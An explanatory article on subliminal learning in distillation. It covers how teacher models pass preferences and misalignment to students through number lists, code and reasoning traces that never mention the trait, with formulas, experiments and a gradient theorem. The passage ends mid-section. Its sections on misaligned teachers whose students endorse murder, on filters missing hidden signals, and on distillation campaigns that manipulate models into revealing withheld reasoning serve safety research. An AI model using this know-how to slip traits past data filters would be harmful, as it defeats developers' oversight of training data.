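# How much of a teacher model's dispositions survive when only sampled text is passed on

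## Teachers, students and the forms in which a teacher's output is passed on

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it to make small, cheap versions of large ones and to merge several specialised models into one. The student can pick up the teacher's preferences, habits and misbehaviour along with the skills developers want, sometimes from text that never mentions these traits. Developers can pass on the teacher's output as plain text, which contains only what the teacher wrote, or add the probability of everything it might have written instead.

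*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard case. The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time when asked, up from 12% before training. The lists used only sixteen different characters, none of them letters. Such lists are an example of carrier data, which is teacher output on a subject unrelated to the trait. When a student acquires a trait from carrier data, the process is called subliminal learning.

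### Logits, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). At each position the model computes one number per entry from all the tokens so far. This number is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into next-token probabilities that add up to one:

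$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a setting that sharpens the distribution when low and flattens it when high. Suppose only three tokens can follow "My favourite animal is the", and the teacher's logits are 2 for "owl", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at temperature 2 about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Someone who reads "cat" in the finished text cannot tell whether its probability was 0.24 or 0.99.

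### The three channels and their losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three channels from teacher to student and gives the loss for each. In the formulas below, $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the next-token probabilities of the teacher and student, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it.

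Supervised fine-tuning on sampled text uses responses that the teacher has written:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_T}\Big[\sum_i \log p_S(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

At each position, the student receives only the token the teacher sampled, also called a hard label. If that token was "cat", training makes the student more likely to produce "cat", and the data doesn't record that the teacher gave "owl" nearly three times the probability of "cat".

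Training on the full distribution, also known as soft labels, needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric. If the student gives each of the three animals a probability of one third, $\mathrm{KL}(p_T \| p_S)$, the forward direction, is 0.27, while $\mathrm{KL}(p_S \| p_T)$, the reverse direction, is 0.31. Askin and colleagues use the forward direction on text written by the teacher:

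$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_T}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

The student is now trained on all three probabilities at the position where the text contains only "cat". With unlimited text, both losses would move the student towards the same distribution, but a real corpus is finite and gives a noisier estimate of it.

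Full distributions are bulky. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens. Storing 262,000 probabilities for each of them, at two bytes apiece, would take more than seven million terabytes. Many developers therefore keep only the K most likely tokens at each position. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a top-K loss that at a single position reads

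$$\sum_{v \in S_K} p_T(v)\,\big[\log p_T(v) - \log p_S(v)\big]$$

where $S_K$ is the set of the K tokens with the highest teacher probability. They leave the retained probabilities as they are. In *Let the Data Decide* (2026), the researchers cut the teacher's logits down to the top K before computing its probabilities, and they can apply a temperature to the teacher alone. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses the whole vocabulary and one temperature for both models. Google's recipe for Gemma 3 is different again. It draws 256 tokens per position at random, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, sets all the others to zero and rescales, so that an unlikely token occasionally gets in.

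In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. The version that Askin and colleagues study has this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_i \log p_S(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_T(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

Here the student trains on text it has sampled itself, and the teacher provides only one number for each token, the log of the probability it would have given that token. If the student writes "dog", the difference inside the brackets is 1.31 and training makes "dog" less likely. If it writes "owl", the difference is −0.69 and training makes "owl" more likely. The average of these differences over the student's samples is the reverse KL divergence, 0.31.

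Other implementations compute that divergence exactly, over the whole vocabulary at every position of the student's text. Tang and colleagues do this in their main on-policy experiments, so their students receive the teacher's complete distribution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compares both versions on competition mathematics and reports that the full-vocabulary version performs consistently better but uses more memory.

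"On-policy" specifies only which model writes the text. How much information the teacher provides about each position and the direction of the KL divergence are separate choices. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) distinguishes the choice of writer, which determines the passages on which the two models are compared, from the direction of the divergence, which determines how their differences on those passages are weighted. An experiment that compares sampled text with on-policy distillation changes at least two of these three choices, so its result is harder to interpret than a comparison of sampled text with full distributions on the same documents.

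### Dispositions, capabilities and stated content

A disposition, or trait, is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a preference for owls, a habit of flattery or a readiness to cheat. Researchers measure it by how often the behaviour appears across many prompts where the model could have behaved otherwise. A capability is the ability to get something right, which they measure by accuracy. Stated content is what a text asserts or mentions. Developers mostly use distillation to transfer capabilities and mostly filter for unwanted content, so a disposition can pass from teacher to student without anyone requesting or noticing it.

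Cloud and colleagues count a text as semantically related to a trait if it refers to the trait or has an association with it, but they concede that this definition is not clear-cut. Under it, the number 33 is related to France because it is the country's telephone code. Carrier data can also convey things other than dispositions. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and trained students only on number lists from that teacher. The students' GSM8K scores rose with the amount of data, while the scores of students trained on shuffled lists stayed flatter.

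### How a teacher gets its trait

To measure transfer, researchers need a teacher with a known trait, and they usually add the trait themselves. The easiest method is a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. Cloud and colleagues' owl prompt begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the student in the owl experiment started from the same weights as its teacher.

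Fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights through further training. To make a misaligned teacher, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with security holes. Earlier work had found that this training causes bad behaviour far beyond programming. Tang and colleagues wanted something closer to ordinary training data for their on-policy experiments, so they fine-tuned small models on synthetic documents that present a given animal as the one people love most.

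Many such experiments train the student, the teacher or both with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the new weights are $W + BA$. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and it limits how much can change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The choice of method matters for the evidence because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model when they trained all the weights.

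An experimenter can also give a model a trait with a steering vector, a fixed direction $v$ added to the model's internal activations $h$ while it runs. The activations become $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights and the prompt stay the same.

### Control students and the recovered share

Training on ten thousand number lists changes a model whichever teacher wrote them. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a student trained on number lists from an eagle-loving teacher lost four percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A student's score after training therefore reflects both the teacher's trait and the side effects of the format and training recipe. The two can be separated by comparing the student with a control that starts from the same weights and goes through the same training, but on output from a teacher without the trait.

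As controls, Cloud and colleagues used numbers from an unprompted model and from teachers that favored a different animal. When students were trained on numbers from those teachers, the rate at which they chose the target animal did not rise and often fell. For the misaligned teacher, Cloud and colleagues built controls by fine-tuning on similar-looking but harmless code. Tang and colleagues gave their on-policy controls a placebo teacher, fine-tuned on synthetic documents that mention no animals. Dong and colleagues report the student's score minus the control student's score.

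That difference shows whether a trait has passed, but not how large a part of it. The recovered share relates it to the distance that the student could have travelled:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{control}}}$$

In an invented example, a teacher names the owl in 90% of its answers, a student trained on its number lists does so in 50%, and a control student in 10%. The recovered share is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or one half. If the untrained model named the owl 20% of the time, using that figure as the baseline would give (50 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 43%, and would miss that training on number lists in itself makes the owl a less frequent answer. If a second student, trained on the teacher's full distributions, names the owl in 74% of its answers and its own control is also at 10%, its recovered share is 80%. Sampled text then passed on five eighths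 as much of the preference as the full distributions did.

The measure is unreliable when the teacher scores barely higher than the control, because the denominator is then small and noise can greatly change the result. Some experiments also lack a control student for each channel. Askin and colleagues, for example, report the rate of bad answers for teachers, students and an untrained base model (6.7% for Llama-3.1-8B), so a share calculated from these figures uses the base model as the control. A teacher's score may also be a poor guide to what it can pass on. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end of the synthetic documents to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before, but much less of the bias reached the student.

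### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders usually get only text from a teacher model. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) distils from two strong Chinese models as black boxes, using their written solutions but no weights, logits or hidden reasoning. Such training also happens at industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, but the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory.

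Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, are especially valuable as training text, and some developers withhold them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that the final answer leaves out. Published traces are sampled text like any other, and Dong and colleagues count traces among the outputs used to train the smaller variants in recent model families. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained its small models on responses that its larger ones had written with and without visible reasoning. It then had the small models write their own responses and trained them to match the logits of a larger Qwen3 model.

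A company that owns the teacher can pass on its output in any form. Google trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation, using 256 sampled logits per token in pre-training and a large instruction-tuned teacher in post-training. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's.

In 2026 several developers turned to on-policy distillation in the last stage of training to merge specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields into one model. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of its previous model and distilled more than ten teachers into one student, using the reverse KL divergence over the full vocabulary. It rejected the estimate from sampled tokens, which requires less computation, because the estimate's high variance often made training unstable. To avoid storing over 100,000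 logits per token, DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state and recomputes the logits when needed. Memory is now less of an obstacle. *LoongSage* (2026) describes a training framework with sampled-token, top-K and full-vocabulary versions. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the full-vocabulary version needed only about 17 gigabytes more per processor.

Practice varies, though. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists over the full vocabulary, whereas *Motif 3* (2026) reports passing on only the teacher's log probability for each token that the student wrote, although the full vocabulary was also available. Neither team used rewards for correct answers at this stage, so the specialists' probabilities were the whole training signal. A disposition that a specialist had acquired in its own training was therefore part of the target to the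 extent that it affected those probabilities.

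## Traits passed on through text that never mentions them

Text can pass on a trait through its meaning. If a teacher fills its stories with wise and beautiful owls, readers can recognise the preference, and a student from any model family can pick it up. Text can also pass on a trait through statistical regularities that mean nothing to a reader, such as a slight tendency to write 347 after certain other numbers. Such a regularity can pass on the preference only to a student whose internal connections link it to owls in the same way as the teacher's do.

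Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, distinguish semantic from non-semantic shifts in the teacher's output by their cause. A semantic shift comes from relationships that the model learned from its training data. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for example, because people say that cats have nine lives. A non-semantic shift comes from accidental connections inside the network, which can arise from random initialisation or from squeezing many concepts into too little space.

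*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how meaningless text could convey a preference for owls. A steering vector for owls makes a model favour owls, as a corresponding vector would in other models, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in a way specific to that model. On this account, a student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires the vector, and so comes to favour owls too.

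### Borderline cases

A signal can be undetectable to people even when it isn't specific to one model. Nobody would notice a few extra nines in ten thousand lists, for example, but other models have also read about cats' nine lives and might connect the nines with cats.

Numbers with negative associations raise a similar problem. Before training students on numbers from a misaligned teacher, Cloud and colleagues removed every list that contained any of 34 suspect numbers, which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had proposed. Some have obvious associations, such as 666 and 187, the section of the California penal code on murder. Others have weaker ones. The number 42 can sound like "to die" in Japanese, and 99 was included because of the phrase "99 problems". An imaginative person can find a sinister association for almost any number, so no such list can prove that the remaining data are free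 of meaning.

A recognisable writing style is harder to classify. Suppose a misaligned teacher writes unusually curt solutions to mathematics problems. Any reader could learn to spot the curtness and any student would imitate it, although the solutions contain nothing about the teacher's values. If curtness is the trait under study, its transfer is not subliminal, because every line displays it. If the trait is misalignment, the curtness is only a clue, and it will make a student misaligned only if that student associates curt prose with hostility. Models trained on similar human writing may well share this association, in which case the style would affect many of them. Some texts also seem ordinary until a reader knows what to look for. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a heavily filtered dataset that still contains subtle references to its target.

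Inspecting the text cannot settle such cases, so which students acquire the trait is better evidence. If the text conveys the trait through its meaning, students from other model families should acquire it too, and a model that reads the text in its prompt should be able to pick it up. Cloud and colleagues tested both predictions.

### Number lists from a teacher with a favourite

All the experiments by Cloud and colleagues follow the plan of the owl experiment, with a filter that removes unsuitable responses before the student trains on the rest. For the main experiment, they made ten teachers from GPT-4.1 nano, five with a favourite animal and five with a favourite tree. The system prompt stated the preference and included an instruction to imbue answers with love for the animal or tree.

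Each request gave the teacher a few numbers and asked for more. Willison's blog post *Subliminal Learning* (2025) transcribes an abbreviated example from the researchers' illustration, in which the prompt is "Extend this list: 693, 738, 556." and the teacher adds 347 and 982. Cloud and colleagues collected 30,000 completions from each teacher and discarded the 23% to 38% that broke the number format. They then drew 10,000 at random from each teacher's remaining completions, so that every student had the same amount of data. An eleventh dataset came from GPT-4.1 nano without a system prompt. Each student went through its dataset ten times.

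The researchers then asked each student for its favourite animal or tree in 50 wordings, took 200 answers to each wording and counted how often the target word appeared. They repeated the training five times. All ten students named their teachers' favourites more often after training, with the owl student rising from 12% to more than 60%. Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), attributes the 12% to a student whose teacher had no favourite, but it is the untrained model's rate.

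Cloud and colleagues chose the animals and trees partly based on preliminary trials, which could have made the effect look stronger than it was. They got similar results in a follow-up with 15 animals chosen by a fixed rule, and with teachers given their preference by fine-tuning on the evaluation questions instead of by a prompt. The effect was weaker when the researchers asked students to write children's stories or answer multiple-choice questions, and a few students did not move towards their teacher's preference on those tests.

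Open models were less consistent. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B showed large effects for a few animals, including the cat, the penguin and the phoenix, and weak or negative effects for most others. The results became steadier when the researchers put a few numbers before the question to make it look more like the training data. In Gemma 3 4B, the target animal's frequency rose by an average of 31% relative to its starting rate, but fell by 8% in students trained on ordinary numbers.

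*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a Qwen2.5-7B teacher biased toward cats. The untrained model named the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, a control student in 2.9%, and the biased teacher's student in 91.1%. The teacher's own rate was 90.1%, so sampled text alone passed on the entire preference in this case, a recovered share of about one. However, a preference for cats is among those Qwen transmits most readily.

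These percentages don't quite show that the student has come to prefer owls. In the online discussion of the work, a reader who had replicated the owl experiment reported that the student also named the owl as its least favourite animal in about 1% of answers, which the original model practically never did. The student also answered "owl" more often when the reader asked for any three-letter word. At least part of the effect may therefore be that training made the word "owl" more likely in general. This explanation is much less plausible for misalignment, because no single word expresses it.

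### Code, reasoning and misaligned teachers

To test more realistic data, Cloud and colleagues had the owl-loving teacher and its counterparts write short Python programs, such as a web page that confirms a password reset. The prompts forbade comments and unusual variable names, but between 2.5% and 5.4% of the responses still named the teacher's favourite animal or tree. The researchers removed these, then used GPT-4.1 to find subtler references, which eliminated less than 1% more. They trained each student on 10,814 of the remaining programs, and again every student moved towards its teacher's favourite.

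The misaligned teacher was fine-tuned on insecure code. One control teacher was fine-tuned on secure code, and another on the same insecure code but with prompts that asked for it for educational purposes. The second control separates the effect of the bad code itself from the effect of the circumstances in which a model writes it. Each teacher wrote number lists, and each student trained on 10,000 of them after the 34 suspect numbers had been removed.

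To measure misalignment, Cloud and colleagues asked each student eight harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 200 times each. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and ratings below 30 counted as misaligned. The student of the misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, the control students less than 1% and the original GPT-4.1 never. Each question ended with a request for about nine words, one per line, to make the answers resemble the number lists. The researchers found that this format increased the effect, so the 10% would probably be lower in ordinary conversation. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, the misaligned teacher's student made 2% more false statements.

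The researchers also had the teachers reason through GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They kept a completion only if its answer was correct and GPT-4.1 rated it at least 78 out of 100 for alignment. These filters removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's completions, compared with 23% and 12% for the control teachers. The remaining completions look innocent; in one, the teacher works out how far a guard walks if he circles a warehouse eight times. Nevertheless, about 8% of the student's answers to the harmless questions were misaligned, and some recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity. The control students' rate of misaligned answers again stayed below 1%.

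Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed meaningful references to the traits, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. The reasoning experiment is the most vulnerable to this objection, because natural language offers many ways to hint at bad intentions. Cloud and colleagues found that their judge's scores hardly distinguished the misaligned teacher's reasoning from a control teacher's. The threshold of 78 also rejected 37% of the control teacher's completions. This could be because the text contained no signs of misalignment or because the judge was poor at detecting them.

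### Conditions in which the trait did not pass

Besides inspecting the data, Cloud and colleagues therefore trained students on number lists from teachers of a different model type, using only animals that both models could transmit to copies of themselves. If the lists referred to owls in a way the researchers had overlooked, an unrelated model should be able to learn from the reference too. Of the four OpenAI models tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reliably influenced each other. According to an OpenAI developer, these two started from the same initialisation, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano did not. Preferences also did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. Later work found some transfer between model families, but if the lists had referred to the animals in a plain way, transfer would not have depended so closely on a shared initialisation.

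In another test, the researchers put the training examples in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt without changing its weights. Even with the whole dataset in the prompt, it chose the target animal no more often than before. When the researchers asked a model to identify the trait behind a dataset, it did no better than chance. Alex Cloud cited this result in Scientific American in reply to Hickok's suspicion, saying that even the model that wrote the numbers cannot identify which trait they go with. Both tests would very likely have detected the trait if the dataset had been ten thousand texts openly praising owls.

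Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Shuffling within a response keeps the same numbers, so if a teacher that loves cats produced extra nines, they would still be there. Most of the signal must therefore lie in the order of the numbers or in how they follow from the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the associations of individual numbers.

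Hadley and Gultepe tried to distinguish signals carried by learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine, from those carried by accidental connections inside the model. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same noisy copy of each as both teacher and student. Noise should blur the learned associations, but it also creates new accidental connections, which teacher and student share. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that this does not prove that accidental connections are the only carrier in the original models.

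The case for a model-specific signal is strongest for animal preferences in number lists, because Cloud and colleagues ran the cross-model and in-context tests with preferences. For misalignment in reasoning traces, they rely more on the filters and on analogy with the preference results.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training a student to imitate its teacher on any subject brings it closer to what the teacher learned on another. The proof concerns gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight and then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it.

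The first premise is a shared initialisation: teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher then takes one small step of size $\varepsilon$ to reduce some loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, for example one that rewards a liking for owls:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta\theta_T, \qquad \Delta\theta_T = -\nabla \mathcal{L}_T(\theta_0)$$

Finally, the student takes one gradient step, $\alpha\,\Delta\theta_S$, to match the teacher's complete outputs on inputs $x$ from any distribution $D$, including one unrelated to owls. The student's loss can be squared error or the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities, which has the same gradient as the forward KL divergence.

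From these premises it follows that $\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \geq 0$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, which means that the student does not move against the teacher's direction. Before the teacher's step the two models agree on every input, so the student has nothing to correct. Any pull on the student must come from the change that the step made in the teacher's outputs. Let $v(x)$ be the list of changes in the logits for input $x$, per unit of $\varepsilon$. The proof then yields, up to terms of order $\varepsilon^2$,

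$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \approx \varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[v(x)^\top M(x)\, v(x)\big]$$

For the cross-entropy loss, $M$ is the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ contains the model's original probabilities. The expression in brackets is then the variance of the logit changes under those probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's step changed every logit by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

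To first order, the student's step changes the teacher's loss $\mathcal{L}_T$ by $-\alpha\,\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T$. The student therefore improves on the loss that gave the teacher its preference for owls, without having trained on it, unless the student's step is exactly perpendicular to the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues expect perpendicular steps only in contrived cases, for instance if $\mathcal{L}_T$ depends only on weights that don't affect the imitation.

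A toy model with two weights illustrates the argument. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input, and the teacher and student both start with weights of (0, 0). Training the teacher to output 2.5 for the "trait" input (3, 4) moves its weights to (0.3, 0.4). The student is trained only on the teacher's output for the unrelated input (1, 0), which is 0.3. One step on the squared error, at a learning rate of one half, moves the student's weights to (0.3, 0). Its output for the trait input, which it was never trained on, rises from 0 to 0.9. If the student had been trained on the input (4, −3) instead, its weights would not have changed, because the teacher's output for that input is 0, the same as before the teacher was trained.

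The same toy example shows why the starting point matters. A student that starts at (1, −0.5) answers 1 to the trait input. Training on (1, 0) moves it to (0.3, −0.5), and its answer drops to −1.1, further from the teacher's 2.5. Most of the correction makes up for the difference between the two starting points, and only a little of it reflects what the teacher has learned. Cloud and colleagues likewise argue that, for networks in general, when the teacher and student have different initialisations, the student's step is, to leading order, the one it would have taken if the teacher had never been trained.

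None of the language-model experiments meets these premises. Their students took many gradient steps and learned from sampled tokens instead of complete outputs, and filters had removed part of the teacher's text. In the main experiment, the teacher had taken no gradient steps, because its preference came from a prompt.

A commenter on the post announcing *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) objected that the paper's theorem offers only a weak guarantee, because it allows the student to move almost at right angles to the teacher, which is roughly what one would have expected from lists of numbers anyway. A co-author replied that ruling out half of the possible directions is informative, because it is not obvious that imitation on one subject can't make two models less alike on another. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had both wrongly answered that it could. But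 the co-author conceded that "armed only with the theorem, I would not have predicted our results".

### Handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea in a setting much closer to the theorem. They used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and a small network with one output for each of the ten digits, plus auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning (50 in the basic version). The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit or a label, and its digit outputs received no training signal.

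The student nevertheless learned to recognise digits, because the auxiliary outputs and the digit outputs draw on the same inner layers. With enough auxiliary outputs, it came close to the teacher's accuracy. In Li and colleagues' version with a smaller network, the student reached 75%, while a student initialised differently from the teacher got 9.5%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy also stayed at chance when they froze the inner layers and trained only the auxiliary output weights.

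The two models do not need identical weights, however. Cloud and colleagues took a student with a different initialisation and first trained it to reproduce the auxiliary outputs of the untrained teacher. The student could then learn from the trained teacher, even with a somewhat different architecture, though it levelled off at around 37% in a version with three auxiliary outputs. The important condition seems to be that the two networks respond similarly at the start. Imitating another developer's model could therefore, in principle, prepare a student to absorb that model's later traits.

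The digit test is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence about sampled text, because the student receives the exact value of every auxiliary output, which is comparable to training on full distributions.

### What the theorem does not predict

The theorem determines the direction of the student's movement but not its size. The formula contains terms that researchers could measure for a given model and dataset, but without those measurements it is consistent with both an increase from 12% to 60% and one too small to detect. The size also depends on the text the student imitates. A co-author noted under the post that a student that imitates the teacher on the words "My favorite animal is" will take on more of the preference than one that imitates number lists.

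The theorem also doesn't establish which traits will pass to the student. It applies to any loss that could have produced the teacher, yet Qwen2.5-7B transmitted a preference for cats and eagles but not for kangaroos or leopards, and the group failed to transmit a tendency to seek wealth. Blank and colleagues could partly predict the outcome for animals from how well a steering vector induces the same preference. The theorem doesn't establish how precisely a trait is transmitted either. The same author wrote that students trained on owl numbers may come to like other birds as well, and doubted that a password of arbitrary length would be transmitted.

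The third gap is that the inequality covers only a single step from the shared starting point, while training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the digit experiment step by step, using three auxiliary outputs and 100 random initialisations. The students' accuracy on digits averaged 55% but ranged from 26% to 76%, a wide spread for nearly ideal conditions. At 78% of the steps, the update that improved imitation also improved digit recognition. The directions that improved each were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared component from each update, the students imitated the auxiliary outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10%. In this small network, a weak alignment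 that persisted over many steps caused nearly all the transfer.

In their analysis of longer training, Li and colleagues attribute this persistence to a component of each update that always pushes the student towards the teacher's task. Changes in the network and interference between examples act as noise. The push accumulates if this noise averages out, which they assume rather than prove. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's outputs at first become more distinctive as it moves away from the shared starting point, which gives the student a clearer signal. If the teacher moves much further, it may become better at its own task while the student recovers a smaller fraction of what the teacher has learned.

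## What a sampled token reveals compared with a full distribution

Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers training on complete outputs, not on sampled text. Researchers compared these two training signals a decade before anyone described subliminal learning, to learn why distillation works so well.

### The missing digit

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a large network on MNIST's handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one to match both the large network's probabilities and the correct labels. On the 10,000 test images, the large network made 67 errors. A small network trained on the correct labels alone made 146, and the distilled one made 74.

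They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these mistakes happened because the student's bias for 3, a fixed number the network adds to that digit's logit, was much too low. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, so the figure is slightly inflated. But changing one number can't teach a network what a 3 looks like, so the student must have learned that during distillation.

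The student had learned what a 3 looks like from images of other digits. For one handwritten 2, the teacher might give the digit 3 a probability of one in a million and the digit 7 one in a billion, while for another 2 the reverse might be true. Thousands of such numbers together describe what makes an image resemble a 3. The correct labels contain none of this information. Labels sampled from the teacher would contain it in principle, but it would take about a million samples for the first image to get a single "3".

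Soft labels can pass on more than a good student could work out from the inputs. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed this with data that, unlike images of digits, had no pattern to learn. They gave points on a plane random labels from three classes and trained a teacher until it had memorised them all. A student trained on the plain labels of 60% of the points got about 30% of the others right, which is no better than guessing. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same points got about 50% of the others right. Only the teacher connected the two groups of points, so the student must have partly reconstructed it.

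### Noise without bias

These results might suggest that sampled labels carry a different and poorer message. In fact the two signals are the same on average. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities at one position. If the student trains on the full distribution, the gradient of its loss with respect to its logits is $p_S - p_T$. If it trains on a sampled token $y$, the gradient is $p_S - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a list with a one for the sampled token and zeros for all the others. Adding and subtracting $p_T$ gives

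$$p_S - e_y = \underbrace{(p_S - p_T)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{(p_T - e_y)}_{\text{noise}}$$

The signal is exactly the gradient from the full distribution. The teacher's probabilities determine how often each token is drawn, so the average of $e_y$ over many draws is $p_T$ and the noise averages to zero. To get from logits to weights, training multiplies the gradient by $J^\top$, where the Jacobian $J$ lists how much each logit changes with each weight. $J$ doesn't depend on which token the software drew, so the equality also holds for the weights:

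$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[J^\top(p_S - e_y)\big] = J^\top(p_S - p_T)$$

Suppose a teacher gives "owl", "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a student gives each a third. Training on the full distribution yields a gradient of (−0.33, 0.09, 0.24). Training moves against the gradient, so "owl" goes up and the other two go down. If the sampled token is "cat", the gradient is (0.33, −0.67, 0.33), which pushes "owl" down. A single sample can therefore push the student the wrong way, and only the average gradient over many samples matches the one from the full distribution.

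Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that soft labels and single sampled labels both give an unbiased estimate of the loss on unlimited data, and that the variance of the soft-label estimate is never higher. The variances are equal only if the student's loss is the same for every label that could occur, for instance when only one label is possible. In a simulation with two overlapping clouds of points, soft labels gave clearly better accuracy when the training set was small, and the advantage shrank as the training set grew.

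Menon and colleagues studied classification, where the labels come from the world and the teacher only estimates their probabilities, so a poor teacher adds bias. This bias disappears when the aim is to copy the teacher, because the teacher's probabilities are then correct by definition. The equality still applies only at each position given the text so far, and only if the software samples from the teacher's unaltered probabilities and nobody selects among the results afterwards.

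### A token at 51%

Suppose only two tokens can come next, the untrained model gives each of them 50%, and a trait raises the first to 51%. Someone with the teacher's soft label can read the shift directly at a single position, while someone with only samples has to estimate it by counting. The share of the first token among $n$ draws has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift of 0.01 equals two standard errors when $n$ is 10,000. Even then, the observed share would exceed 50% by two standard errors only about half the time.

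The KL divergence expresses the same difficulty in a single number:

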